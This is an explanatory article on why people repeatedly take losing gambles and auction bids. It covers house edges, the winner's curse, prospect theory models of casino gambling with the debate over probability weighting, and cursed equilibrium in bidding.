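# Why people keep entering gambles and auctions that lose them money

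## Losing gambles, losing auctions and the puzzle of repeated entry

Gambling means staking money on an uncertain outcome. Casinos, lotteries and bookmakers set their terms so that players as a group get back less than they stake. In some auctions, the winner similarly pays more than the prize turns out to be worth. People keep betting and bidding anyway, many of them every week, and economists and psychologists have offered competing explanations. Some attribute the losses to people miscalculating or misjudging themselves, while others treat them as spending on entertainment.

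### An even-money bet at roulette

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and a green zero. A player who puts a dollar on red wins a dollar if the ball lands in a red pocket and loses the dollar if it lands anywhere else. Casinos call this an even-money bet, and without the zero it would be a fair one. The player wins in 18 cases out of 37 and loses in 19, so the average result of one spin, in dollars, is

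18/37 × (+1) + 19/37 × (−1) = −1/37 ≈ −0.027

That average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is the gamble's expected value. The house edge is the expected loss as a share of the stake, here 2.7%. A bigger stake raises the expected loss in dollars but doesn't change the house edge.

Suppose many players each make this bet 100 times in an evening. They lose $2.70 each on average, but about 36% finish ahead and another 8% break even. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is about $10, almost four times the average loss, so one evening's result is mostly luck. On a wheel with no zero, 46% of players would finish ahead instead of 36%, and nobody could tell the two wheels apart from a single evening's winnings.

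| One-dollar spins on red | Average loss | Standard deviation | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.03 | $1 | 49% |
| 100 | $2.70 | $10 | 36% |
| 1,000 | $27 | $32 | 19% |
| 10,000 | $270 | $100 | 0.3% |

The average loss grows in proportion to the number of spins, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal at 37 × 37 = 1,369 spins. The average loss reaches two standard deviations, roughly the point at which statisticians stop attributing a result to luck, after about 5,500 spins. At 40 spins an hour, a player would need to record the results of some 137 hours of play.

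Other bets on the same wheel make the loss even harder to notice. A dollar on a single number wins $35 with probability 1/37, so the house edge is the same 2.7% as on red. But three hits in 100 spins return $108 for $100 staked, and about 51% of players get at least three and so finish ahead. The average loss equals the standard deviation of the total result only after 46,656 spins. A player who judged bets by how often that player had finished ahead would prefer the single number to red.

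Nobody has to learn the edge at roulette from experience, because anyone can count the pockets. The edge in sports betting is harder to work out. The usual bet on an American football game is on whether a team will beat the point spread, a margin set by the bookmaker. The bettor typically has to risk $110 to win $100, as Javid (2026) explains in *Behavioral Economics in the Age of Sportsbooks*. On those terms, someone who is right half the time faces an edge of 4.5%, and breaking even takes a success rate of 52.4%. Nobody can tell from the terms of the bet whether a given bettor can manage that. Parlays are single bets that pay only if several outcomes all happen. Their edges compound, so three independent point-spread bets rolled into one carry an edge of about 13%. For same-game parlays, which combine outcomes from one match, *The Gamble of Your Life* (Maggiulli, 2026) gives a range of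 20% to 35%.

### What players lose in a year

Regulators measure the size of the gambling business by what players lose. The US National Indian Gaming Commission, a federal agency that helps regulate Native American tribal casinos, defines gross gaming revenue as the amount wagered minus the winnings returned to players. Tribal casinos alone took $46.2 billion by that measure in the 2025 fiscal year, 5.3% more than the year before. The Gambling Commission's *Statistics and research* page puts the market in Great Britain at £17.5 billion for the year to March 2026, or more than £300 per adult. The same regulator's survey found that 47% of adults had gambled in the previous four weeks, including people who bought only a lottery ticket.

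American sports betting has grown fastest. Bettors staked $165 billion with US sportsbooks in 2025, up from $6.6 billion in 2018, the year the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting. According to figures Maggiulli cites, sportsbooks kept 6.7% of stakes in 2018 and 10.1% in 2025, an increase he attributes to parlays. The 2025 share comes to nearly $17 billion.

The industry calls that realised share the hold. It differs from the house edge, the share the bookmaker can expect to keep, because it also reflects luck. In a month when favourites win, the hold can drop even if the terms on offer have not changed. Tupikova (2026), in *US Gaming Revenue Slips in August as Sportsbook Hold Falls*, reported that American commercial gaming took $6.48 billion in August 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, because a lower hold cut sports betting revenue by 15.6%. If a national industry's results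 can swing that much in a month, a bettor who has placed thirty wagers is unlikely to be able to work out the edge from their own results.

### How an auction can cost its winner money

An auction has no built-in house edge, but the winner can lose money even when the seller is honest. Suppose an auctioneer sells a jar of coins to the highest bidder. The coins are worth the same to everybody, but each bidder can only estimate the total by looking at the jar. Economists call this a common-value auction, and the standard commercial example is the sale of drilling rights over an oil field. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are too high, and the person with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most. Winning therefore suggests that one's estimate was too high. Bidders who overlook this and bid close to their estimates will tend to overpay when they win. This is called the winner's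 curse, and bidders can avoid it by bidding well below their own estimates.

People also learn slowly from experience in auctions, but for a different reason. Losing bidders pay nothing, so in an auction with ten bidders, nine get little evidence on whether their own bids were too high. The winner finds out from a single result and may blame any loss on bad luck with that jar.

### Bounded rationality

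In the classical economic model of choice, a person knows the options, knows or can compute the consequences of each, and picks the best. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, spent much of his career arguing that people do not and cannot choose this way. He proposed bounded rationality instead, which his dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines as rational choice that allows for the decision maker's cognitive limits, "limitations of both knowledge and computational capacity". His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes rationality as bounded "when it falls short of omniscience". People may not know all the alternatives, may be uncertain about events outside their control, and may be unable to calculate the consequences.

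Simon also described how people choose without the full calculation. They search until they find an option that meets some standard of good enough, which rises when things go well and falls when they go badly. He called this satisficing. According to McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, two years after the paper that set out the theory. In the 1955 paper, Simon reported "a complete lack of evidence" that people carry out the classical computations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often simplify the pay-offs as well, so that a house seller sorts offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and a chess player sorts positions into won, drawn and lost.

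Simon's last simplification fits gamblers well, though he was not writing about them. A player who remembers only whether each evening ended in a win or a loss, and not the amount, no longer has the information that would reveal the house edge. With the single-number bet, such a player would remember more winning evenings than losing ones.

Still, bounded rationality explains some of these cases better than others. At roulette the full calculation is one subtraction and one division, so a limit on computing power explains very little. If bounded rationality matters there, it must be through attention, because people never think to do the sum. A parlay is much harder, since the bettor has to estimate several probabilities and how they depend on each other. The jar of coins poses a different kind of problem, because a bidder must work out in advance what would be true if their bid won, which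 economists call contingent reasoning. In every case the theory is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which workable rule people use instead of full calculation, or why that rule should lead them into losing bets instead of away from them.

### Entering, continuing and coming back

The question "Why do people gamble?" combines three decisions that people make at different times and with different considerations in mind. They decide whether to enter, whether to continue during the session or auction, and whether to come back later.

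People may enter a penny auction, keep bidding and later return for different reasons. In this kind of online sale, every bid costs a fee that the site keeps, and the last bidder wins. Someone might enter because a phone is going for $12, then continue because they have already spent $40 on bids and don't want to waste it. A month later they might return because they remember the phone someone else got for $12 but have lost track of the fees. An explanation for one of these decisions may not explain the others. Money already spent, for example, cannot explain the first bid. Similarly, enjoyment may well explain a first visit to a casino, but it is a less convincing reason for staying until four in the morning to win back the rent.

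When the average participant in a market loses year after year, the same people might be losing repeatedly, or newcomers might be losing for a while, learning and leaving, with others replacing them. The national totals look the same either way, so a researcher has to follow individual accounts over time to tell which is happening.

### Mistake or preference

All three decisions raise the question of whether the losing bettor is making a mistake or acting on a preference. Bettors are making a mistake if they would stop once they understood the facts, and acting on a preference if they know what playing costs and choose to pay it. Someone who bets a dollar a spin on roulette, at 40 spins an hour, loses about $1.08 an hour on average. That is cheap compared with most entertainment, and nothing in economics makes paying it irrational.

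Commentators tend to emphasize either error or entertainment. Javid, a Columbia undergraduate, argues that sportsbooks design their products to exploit predictable errors. Maggiulli, who writes on personal finance, thinks that most people treat gambling as entertainment "with a *known* cost", though he adds that his own grandfather lost over a million dollars and his marriage to gambling. The study behind Stanford's *Sports Bettingʼs Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* found that sports bettors expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar, so many of them evidently don't know the cost.

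Even so, their betting may be only partly a mistake. A bettor can misjudge the price and also enjoy the game, and might bet somewhat less, without stopping, after learning the true price. The useful question is then how much less people would bet if they knew it.

Some bettors fit neither description. The Stanford researchers also found a subset who want to cut down but struggle to do so. They may know the odds well. They keep betting even when the facts are clear, so they are not mistaken by the definition above, but they also do not think betting is worth the money they lose. Their problem is self-control, and better information is unlikely to help much.

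It is also hard to tell why an individual keeps betting from how they react to the facts. Someone who continues after hearing the odds may accept the likely loss, or may think the odds apply to other people. Bettors who say afterwards that it was only for fun may have said something different before the match.

### The candidate explanations

Six explanations recur in the research. Several may apply to the same person at once, so testing each one means looking for something that only it predicts.

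- Overconfidence is too high a view of one's own skill, or of one's rank among others. It predicts losing bets where skill seems to count, as in sports or poker, and no special appetite for a pure lottery at the same odds. A confident person has no extra reason to play roulette unless they think they have a system.
- The pull of a large win. People may treat small probabilities of extreme outcomes as if they were larger than they are, which economists call probability weighting. Such people will accept a worse house edge in return for a longer shot, and will do so on their very first bet, with no illusion of skill.
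- Sunk costs and loss chasing. Two people face the same odds, hold the same beliefs and differ only in what they have lost so far tonight. On this account they will choose differently, and on most of the others they should not.
- Poor feedback: players and bidders would learn if they could, but their results are too noisy or come too rarely. Losing play should then shrink once somebody hands them a clear running total, and it should last longest in games with widely scattered results.
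- Failure of contingent reasoning applies mainly to auctions. Bidders should overpay even when they understand the rules and take no pleasure in the contest, and should do better when they no longer have to reason about an event that hasn't happened yet.
- Enjoyment of the bet itself, or the utility of gambling. People who bet for this reason should carry on after learning the price. They should also turn down the same gamble without the game, for instance a monthly letter telling them whether their bank balance had gone up or down by a dollar.

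## Models of the gambler: why a losing bet can look attractive

The standard economic model of choice under risk predicts that people will refuse bets that lose money on average. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each level of wealth, averages those utilities weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. Economists usually assume that the utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. Such a person will refuse a fair coin toss for $100, because the $100 they might lose is worth more to them than the $100 they might win. They will also refuse a bet with negative expected value, since it amounts to a fair bet plus a fee.

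Barberis (2009) points out in *A Model of Casino Gambling* that this model is useful for many purposes but cannot explain casinos. One possible explanation is that gamblers misjudge the odds, which later experiments examine directly. The models below keep the assumption that gamblers know the odds and change another one.

### Utility that curves upward

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage changed the shape of the utility curve to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Their curve is concave at low wealth, bends upward over a middle range, and becomes concave again above it. Someone just below the middle range insures their house because a fire would push them down to where each lost dollar hurts more. They also buy a lottery ticket because a big win would carry them through the range where each extra dollar is worth more than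 the last.

One reason for such a range is a large purchase that cannot be made in parts. Suppose someone has $500 and needs a $5,000 car to take a better job. Keeping the $500 is worth 5 units of utility to them, having nothing is worth 0, and having the car is worth 60. A $500 bet with a 9% chance of paying $5,000 loses $50 on average, but its expected utility is 0.09 × 60 = 5.4, which is more than 5, so they take it. If the car came in ten parts, each useful by itself and worth a little less than the last, they would have no reason to gamble.

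This explains an occasional desperate bet well but habitual play poorly. The person who needs the car should bet once, because rebetting the money over hundreds of small spins exposes far more of it to the house edge and makes $5,000 harder to reach. Small stakes are a bigger problem for this account. Red wins on 18 roulette pockets and loses on 19, so a $1 bet on it is worth taking only if the next dollar gained is worth at least 19/18 as much as the last dollar already held. A player who would accept that bet at every level of wealth from their current one to $100 more must value the hundredth dollar at more than 200 times the first, which no one does.

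### A small utility of gambling

In 1993, the economist John Conlisk kept the concave utility curve and added a small utility from the gamble itself. Barberis describes this added utility as the enjoyment of suspense while the bet plays out, and distinguishes it from pleasures that accompany betting, such as an evening out with friends.

Even a tiny added term can make a small bet attractive, because a small bet costs so little. For someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, a common textbook form of the concave curve, a $1 bet on red costs 2.7 cents in expected loss and practically nothing for the risk, so three cents' worth of suspense is enough to make them play. A $1,000 bet on red costs them $27 in expected loss, plus about $10 to compensate for the risk. If the value of the suspense grows more slowly than the stake, they bet small sums and insure against large losses, as many people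 do.

The restriction to small amounts matters because if enjoyment could be any size, it could explain any bet, and nobody could test the explanation. Even with the restriction, the model explains little about what a gambler does after the first bet. Barberis leaves enjoyment out of his own model to see how much his mechanism can explain without it, but he suspects that enjoyment matters at least as much in casinos.

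### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. Both versions keep the weighted sum but change the weights and the assumptions about what people value.

People in this theory value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for a gain or loss of x dollars, with the parameters they estimated for their median subject, is

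v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent below 1 makes a second $100 matter less than the first, whether won or lost. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to escape a loss. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that losing a dollar hurts more than twice as much as winning one pleases.

Probabilities enter through a weighting function,

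w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

with δ estimated at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When δ equals 1 the function returns p unchanged. Below 1, it raises small probabilities and lowers middling and large ones. If a gamble has several possible gains, the largest gets the weight w(p) of its own probability. The next largest gets w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The effect is to give extra weight to extreme outcomes that are also unlikely.

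Now take a ticket that costs $1 and pays $80 with a 1% chance. The buyer ends up $79 ahead with probability 0.01 and $1 behind with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.79 − 0.99 = −0.20, a house edge of 20%. In prospect theory the 1% counts as about 5.5%, and the 99% chance of loss counts as about 94.5%. The $79 gain has a value of 79^0.88 ≈ 46.8 and the $1 loss has a value of −2.25. The ticket is therefore worth

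0.055 × 46.8 − 0.945 × 2.25 ≈ +0.46

which is what a sure gain of about 41 cents would be worth, and the person buys it. With the true probabilities in place of the weights, the same sum comes to −1.76. Probability weighting explains the whole purchase, and it does so in spite of loss aversion.

Applying the same formulas to the two roulette bets gives an odd ranking.

| $1 bet | House edge | True chance of winning | Weight of the win | Value in prospect theory |
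|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket paying $80 | 20% | 1% | 5.5% | +0.46 |
| Single number at roulette | 2.7% | 2.7% | 9.5% | +0.16 |
| Red at roulette | 2.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | −0.63 |

The gambler in this model is most attracted to the bet with by far the worst edge. In roulette, bets on a single number and on red lose the same amount on average, yet this gambler takes the single number and refuses red. This pattern fits the popularity of lotteries and parlays, and later work on lottery sales tests it on real purchases.

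In the theory, the 5.5% is the weight people give an outcome, not their estimate of its odds. Barberis stresses in *The Psychology of Tail Events* that Kahneman and Tversky told their subjects the exact probabilities, so a false belief cannot explain their choices. He considers overestimating a probability a mistake but is less sure that overweighting one is. A person can do both, for example by judging a 0.1% chance to be 0.2% and then giving it a weight above 0.2%. Either can lead someone to buy a ticket, so purchases alone can't show whether the buyer has a wrong belief or a taste for long shots.

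Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who sampled gambles for themselves, without being told the probabilities, gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because the rare outcome never turned up in the small samples they drew. Slot machine players may likewise have only past results to go on, whereas lotteries print their odds. Barberis suspects that people outside the laboratory often work out the odds by reasoning, and that they may overweight rare events even when they learn from experience.

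### Five coin flips in Barberis's casino

Barberis showed that prospect theory can explain casino gambling, even though most table games offer something closer to an even bet, like red in roulette, than to a lottery ticket's small chance of a large win. Visitors choose when to leave, so they can plan to quit if they are losing and continue if they are winning, which gives the whole visit a small chance of a large win.

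Barberis's model casino offers up to five rounds, each a 50:50 chance to win or lose $10. After each round, the gambler either goes home or plays on. The bets are fair, though Barberis found similar results when he cut the chance of winning to 46%. The gambler measures gains and losses from the money they walked in with, as people usually do when they ask a friend back from a casino, "How much did you win?" At every point, the gambler chooses whatever maximises the prospect theory value of their total gain or loss when they leave.

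In one of his examples, α, the exponent on gains and losses, is 0.95, δ is 0.5 for both gains and losses, and loss aversion is 1.5. These parameters make a single flip unattractive, with a value of about −1.6. The best plan is roughly to keep playing while ahead and leave otherwise. A gambler who loses the first flip goes home $10 down, while one who wins it continues until the fifth round or until their winnings fall back to zero. Under this plan, the 32 equally likely sequences of five flips reduce to five results.

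| Result | Probability | Weight | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$50 | 1/32 (3.1%) | 13.1% | +5.39 |
| +$30 | 3/32 (9.4%) | 8.2% | +2.07 |
| +$10 | 2/32 (6.3%) | 3.0% | +0.27 |
| $0 | 10/32 (31.3%) | – | 0 |
| −$10 | 1/2 (50%) | 35.4% | −4.73 |

The average is still exactly zero, but the worst possible loss is now $10 and the best possible gain is $50, so the series of coin flips resembles a lottery ticket. The gambler enters because the plan is worth about +3.0 to them. Most of that value comes from the 1-in-32 chance of five wins, which the gambler weights at four times its probability.

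Barberis repeated the calculation for 8,000 combinations of the parameters. The gambler entered in 1,813 of them, and in 1,021 of those planned to stay longer when winning than when losing. These counts describe a grid of possible preferences, not shares of the population. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, with a loss aversion of 2.25, does not enter a casino that offers only five rounds but does enter one that offers 26 or more, because more rounds allow a bigger and rarer win.

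### Why the plan falls apart

Once inside, the gambler wants to do nearly the opposite of what they planned. Suppose the first flip loses. The plan was to leave with −$10, which has a value of −13.4. One more flip would end at either −$20 or zero. The loss of $20 has a value of −25.8, but its 50% chance counts as only 35%, so the flip is worth −9.1 and the gambler prefers to keep playing.

Before entering, the gambler would have rejected that same extra flip. At that point, it replaces a 50% chance of losing $10 with a 25% chance of losing $20. The $10 loss contributes −4.7 to the value of the plan. The 25% chance is weighted as 27%, so the $20 loss contributes −6.9. Halving a probability from 50% to 25% lowers its weight by only a quarter, while halving it from 100% to 50% lowers its weight by nearly two thirds. The decision changes because of this difference and the gambler's willingness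 to gamble to escape a loss.

Winning also changes the calculation. A gambler enters the casino planning to take a fifth flip if they win the first four, for a chance to be $50 ahead. At that point the chance of winning all five is 1 in 32, and they give it much more weight than it deserves. After four wins they are $40 ahead and the chance of reaching $50 is one in two, but they now give it too little weight, so they stop and keep the $40. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan for a later moment is no longer the best choice once that moment arrives.

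How gamblers then behave depends on whether they foresee this. Barberis calls gamblers who don't foresee it "naive". They enter planning to cut their losses, but then stay as long as possible when losing and leave early when ahead. In all 1,021 cases where the plan was to keep playing while winning, they did roughly the reverse. When the odds favour the house, naive gamblers also usually stay longer on average than gamblers who keep to the plan, so they lose more.

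Gamblers who foresee the reversal and can't prevent it mostly stay away, entering in only 753 of the 8,000 cases. They know they would end up with many small wins and a few big losses, which is unattractive because they overweight the extremes. Barberis suggests this may partly explain why most Americans don't gamble in casinos.

Other gamblers foresee the problem and limit how much they can bet by bringing a small amount of cash and leaving their bank card at home, though Barberis knows of this habit only from anecdotal reports. Casinos have reason to worry about winners who leave early. Some offer free meals and rooms to people who are ahead, which Barberis interprets as a way to keep them there.

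The model is unusual in using a single mechanism to explain why people start gambling, keep playing and come back. They come back only if they don't learn from earlier visits, and Barberis distinguishes two kinds of naivety. People who don't expect to be tempted to keep playing may notice the temptation after enough visits, but those who expect it and believe they will resist next time may take much longer to learn. The model's central prediction is that people play longer than they planned when they are losing. Experimenters have since tested this by asking people for a plan beforehand.

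### The gambler who never stops

In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack get a much more extreme result from a variant of Barberis's casino. They prove that naive gamblers with cumulative prospect theory preferences never stop, even at terrible odds, if they can bet in small amounts for as long as they like. If the game loses money on average and the gambler has finite money, bankruptcy is almost certain.

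The proof first shows that, at any level of wealth, a person with these preferences will accept some small gamble with an unlikely gain and a likely, smaller loss, even if its expected value is slightly negative. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and loss aversion of 2.25, the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2%. A gambler can turn almost any game into such a bet by planning to quit after either a small loss or a much larger gain. Ebert and Strack describe the gambler's reasoning as "If I lose just a little bit more, I will stop." But after the small loss, a new plan of the same kind is attractive, so the gambler keeps planning to stop and never does.

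The theorem requires that probability weighting be strong enough relative to loss aversion, that the gambler be naive, and that small lopsided gambles be available at every point. Barberis's casino fails the last condition because only one or two even-money flips remain near closing time, and a gambler who is ahead can no longer build a long shot out of them. Ebert and Strack showed how much this condition matters by replacing the 50% chance of winning with 1/37, as for a single number at roulette. The gambler with the 1992 preferences then played to the end, however many rounds there were. The theorem may not apply to high-stakes blackjack, since the bets are large and nearly even.

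Real gamblers usually go home long before they are bankrupt. Ebert and Strack regard their own prediction as unrealistic and present it as a problem for the combination of probability weighting and naivety. Gamblers probably stop because they get tired, have jobs or run out of cash, but these limits are not part of the theory, which does not explain why one losing player leaves after an hour and another stays until morning.

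In a later paper, *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, He, Hu and colleagues (2019) fixed the stake at $1, so players could not make their bets as small as they liked. They also removed the closing time and let gamblers toss a coin to decide whether to leave. For most realistic parameter values, a gambler who could commit to a plan would stop at some limited loss, while a naive gambler would have some chance of playing on no matter how much they had lost. This result is weaker than the earlier one, in which naive gamblers never stop, but more believable.

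Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2023), in *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, returned to the model of a casino with a deadline and developed an algorithm that can handle far more rounds than Barberis could. They confirmed his main conclusions with these additional rounds and found that naive gamblers commonly never stop while losing. If gamblers can also randomise, some will enter a casino that allows only a single round. The tendency to stay when behind is therefore much less sensitive to changes in the model than the claim that nobody ever leaves.

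### A taste for long shots, or difficulty in valuing them

All of these results rest on probability weighting, which psychologists and economists mostly measured by asking people what gambles are worth to them. The answers show what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern, in which people overvalue small chances of gain and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse with losses. If this pattern reflects a taste for long shots, ticket buyers get what they want, but Oprea (2024) argued in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that much of it is error.

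Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, 90 boxes might hold $25 and 10 hold nothing, and the subject would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version the boxes were the same, but the subject received the average of all 100, in this case $22.50 for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk should not affect its value, and valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake. To measure how much people valued each set, Oprea had them choose between the boxes and each of a rising series of fixed sums, and recorded where they switched. In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors each.

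People valued the mirrors and the lotteries almost identically. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People whose valuations of mirrors were furthest from the correct value also tended to value lotteries furthest from their expected value, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% showed the usual pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of combining amounts and probabilities into one figure. If he is right, people buy a ticket with a 1% chance of $80 because they are bad at working out what it is worth, and helping them to value it should make it less appealing.

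In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) announced a re-analysis of the study, written with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka. They noted that 75% of the subjects had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants had valued a worse set of boxes above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

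Simonsohn also explained how confusion could produce the pattern. Someone who answers carelessly will tend to pick a figure near the middle of the list. That is far too high for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and far too low for a 90% chance, so careless answers look like probability weighting. They would also produce a correlation between people's answers about lotteries and about mirrors, because the same people are careless about both.

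In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free subjects, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct figure in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lotteries remained. He also objected that the questions were meant to teach the task, and that people made fewer errors as they went through them. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because in the group that understood best, the typical person values mirrors correctly while a sizeable minority makes mistakes that tend in the direction of prospect theory. That group's results do not support the idea that lotteries and mirrors are the same to people, since its typical member treats them differently.

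In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) reported that 55% of subjects in a test he and his co-authors devised valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 boxes of $25. Those who passed the test valued mirrors much closer to the correct amount.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, disputes the interpretation instead. He accepts that people can make the same errors with riskless amounts, but points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that their pattern was rational or confined to risk. They derived it from general features of perception. He sees difficulty as one cause of probability weighting, not a reason to discard it. On this view, prospect theory still describes what people choose, but the ticket buyer may still be losing money by mistake.

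Choices between two options avoid the problem of careless answers near the middle of a list, because people who choose at random split evenly. Barberis reports that people typically prefer a 0.1% chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, so the overweighting appears in these choices. The size of the overweighting is less certain. With the 1992 value function, that preference requires the 0.1% to count as at least 0.23%, whereas the 1992 weighting function makes it 1.4%. The $80 ticket is worth buying only if its 1% chance counts as at least about 4.5%, so someone who weighted small chances just enough to prefer the $5,000 gamble would turn the ticket down.

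## Models of the bidder: how an auction comes to cost more than its prize

In an auction, the cost of winning and the likely worth of the prize to its winner both depend on what the other bidders know and do, whereas a roulette player's odds are the same whoever else is at the table. Economists who model auctions therefore have to describe what bidders believe about one another, as well as what they want. Their models cover two ways of losing money. In a common-value auction, the winner may overestimate the prize's value. In the dollar auction and the penny auction, everyone knows what the prize is worth, but the bidders can together pay more than that.

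### How far the highest estimate overshoots

In the jar-of-coins auction, suppose that each of n bidders has an estimate equal to the true value plus an error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e. To see how far too high the highest estimate is on average, mark the n errors at random on a line of length 2e. They cut the line into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 2e/(n + 1). The largest error sits one gap below the top, so its average is

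e − 2e/(n + 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If e is $12, the highest estimate is too high by an average of $8 with five bidders and $10 with eleven. If everyone bids their own estimate and the winner pays that bid, a jar holding $40 sells for an average of $48 with five bidders and $50 with eleven. Adding bidders increases the winner's average loss even though each person estimates as accurately as before.

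Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little on offshore drilling leases. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, quote the engineers' warning that a company that bids what it thinks a parcel is worth "will, in the long run, be taken for a cleaning".

### What a rational bidder subtracts

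A rational bidder estimates the jar's value on the assumption that their bid will win. When five people all follow the same bidding rule, the winner is the one with the highest estimate, which is $8 too high on average. If they all bid $8 below their estimates, the winner breaks even on average. To make a profit, bidders have to subtract more.

How much more depends on the competition. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding plans in which no bidder could do better by changing only their own plan. For this auction, the formula in Eyster and Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005) puts each bid e below the bidder's estimate, or $12 here, except very close to the lowest possible values. The winner then makes an average profit of 2e/(n + 1), which is $4 with five bidders and $2 with eleven.

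The discount is $12 however many people bid, and it has two parts. The first corrects for the winner's curse. A small change in a bid affects whether it wins only when the bid is about to tie for first place, and an estimate that ties for the highest of five is $7.20 too high on average. That is a little less than the $8 average error of the highest estimate, because another bidder saw an equally high figure. The remaining $4.80 is profit margin. With eleven bidders, the correction grows to $9.82 and the margin shrinks to $2.18. When there are more rivals, the winner's estimate tends to be further above the true value, but competition leaves less room for profit, and in this example the two changes cancel exactly.

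### Buying a company from an owner who knows its value

Acquiring a Company, a simpler problem that Samuelson and Bazerman first described in 1985, involves the same reasoning with only one bidder. A company is worth some amount v to its owner, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the buyer's management it would be worth 1.5v. Only the owner knows v. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts it if it is at least v.

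An accepted offer of 60 loses the buyer 15 on average. The owner accepts 60 only when v is 60 or less, so the average v among accepted offers is 30, which makes the company worth 45 to the buyer. The buyer profits only if v is between 40 and 60, which happens in one accepted offer out of three. Many people instead reason that the company is worth 50 to the owner on average, and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of 60 should leave both better off.

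The same calculation works for any offer B up to 100. The average company whose owner accepts is worth B/2 to the owner and 3B/4 to the buyer, so the buyer loses B/4 on average. The best offer is therefore zero, but in experiments most people have offered between 50 and 75.

Charness and Levin use a version in which v is a whole number to show why the answer is hard to find by trying small changes to the offer. Raising the offer from 59 to 60 gains the buyer 30 if v is exactly 60, because the deal now goes through, and costs the buyer 1 more if v is anything from 0 to 59. The single gain is easy to notice, but the 60 small losses together outweigh it.

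Results are also a poor guide for the buyer, who can expect about 20 profits, 40 losses and 40 refusals in 100 offers of 60. The profits average 15 and the losses average 30, so an attraction to unlikely large wins cannot explain why anyone would make the offer. Overconfidence does not explain much either, because the buyer has no private estimate to be overconfident about. The buyer has failed to work out what the seller's acceptance would reveal about the value.

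### Bidders who neglect what rivals know

Eyster and Rabin built a general model of this failure, which they call cursed equilibrium. Bidders in the model correctly predict how often their rivals will make each possible bid, but they underestimate how closely those bids depend on what the rivals know. A number χ (chi), between 0 and 1, measures this mistake. A bidder with χ = 0 is fully rational, while a "fully cursed" bidder, with χ = 1, sees no connection between rivals' bids and their information. In between, the bidder acts as if there were a probability χ that rivals ignore what they know.

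They illustrate it with a used car priced at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing, or a good car, worth $2,000 to its seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which it is, and at that price will sell only a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer knows that the seller will sell half the time but infers nothing about the car from this, and so values it at $1,500. A buyer whose degree of cursedness is χ values the car at $1,500 × χ, so anyone with χ above two thirds buys a worthless car.

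In the company problem, a fully cursed buyer correctly expects the owner to accept an offer B with probability B/100, but thinks the company will be worth 75 whenever the owner sells. The buyer therefore offers 37.5, which maximises (B/100) × (75 − B). But when the owner accepts this offer, the company is worth about 28 on average, so the buyer loses more than 9.

In the model, a fully cursed bidder for the jar of coins bids their estimate minus 2e/n. This bid includes a profit margin but no correction for the winner's curse.

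| Bidders (e = $12) | Highest estimate too high by | Rational bid | Rational winner's average result | Fully cursed bid | Cursed winner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 | estimate − $12 | +$6.00 | estimate − $8.00 | +$2.00 |
| 5 | $8 | estimate − $12 | +$4.00 | estimate − $4.80 | −$3.20 |
| 11 | $10 | estimate − $12 | +$2.00 | estimate − $2.18 | −$7.82 |

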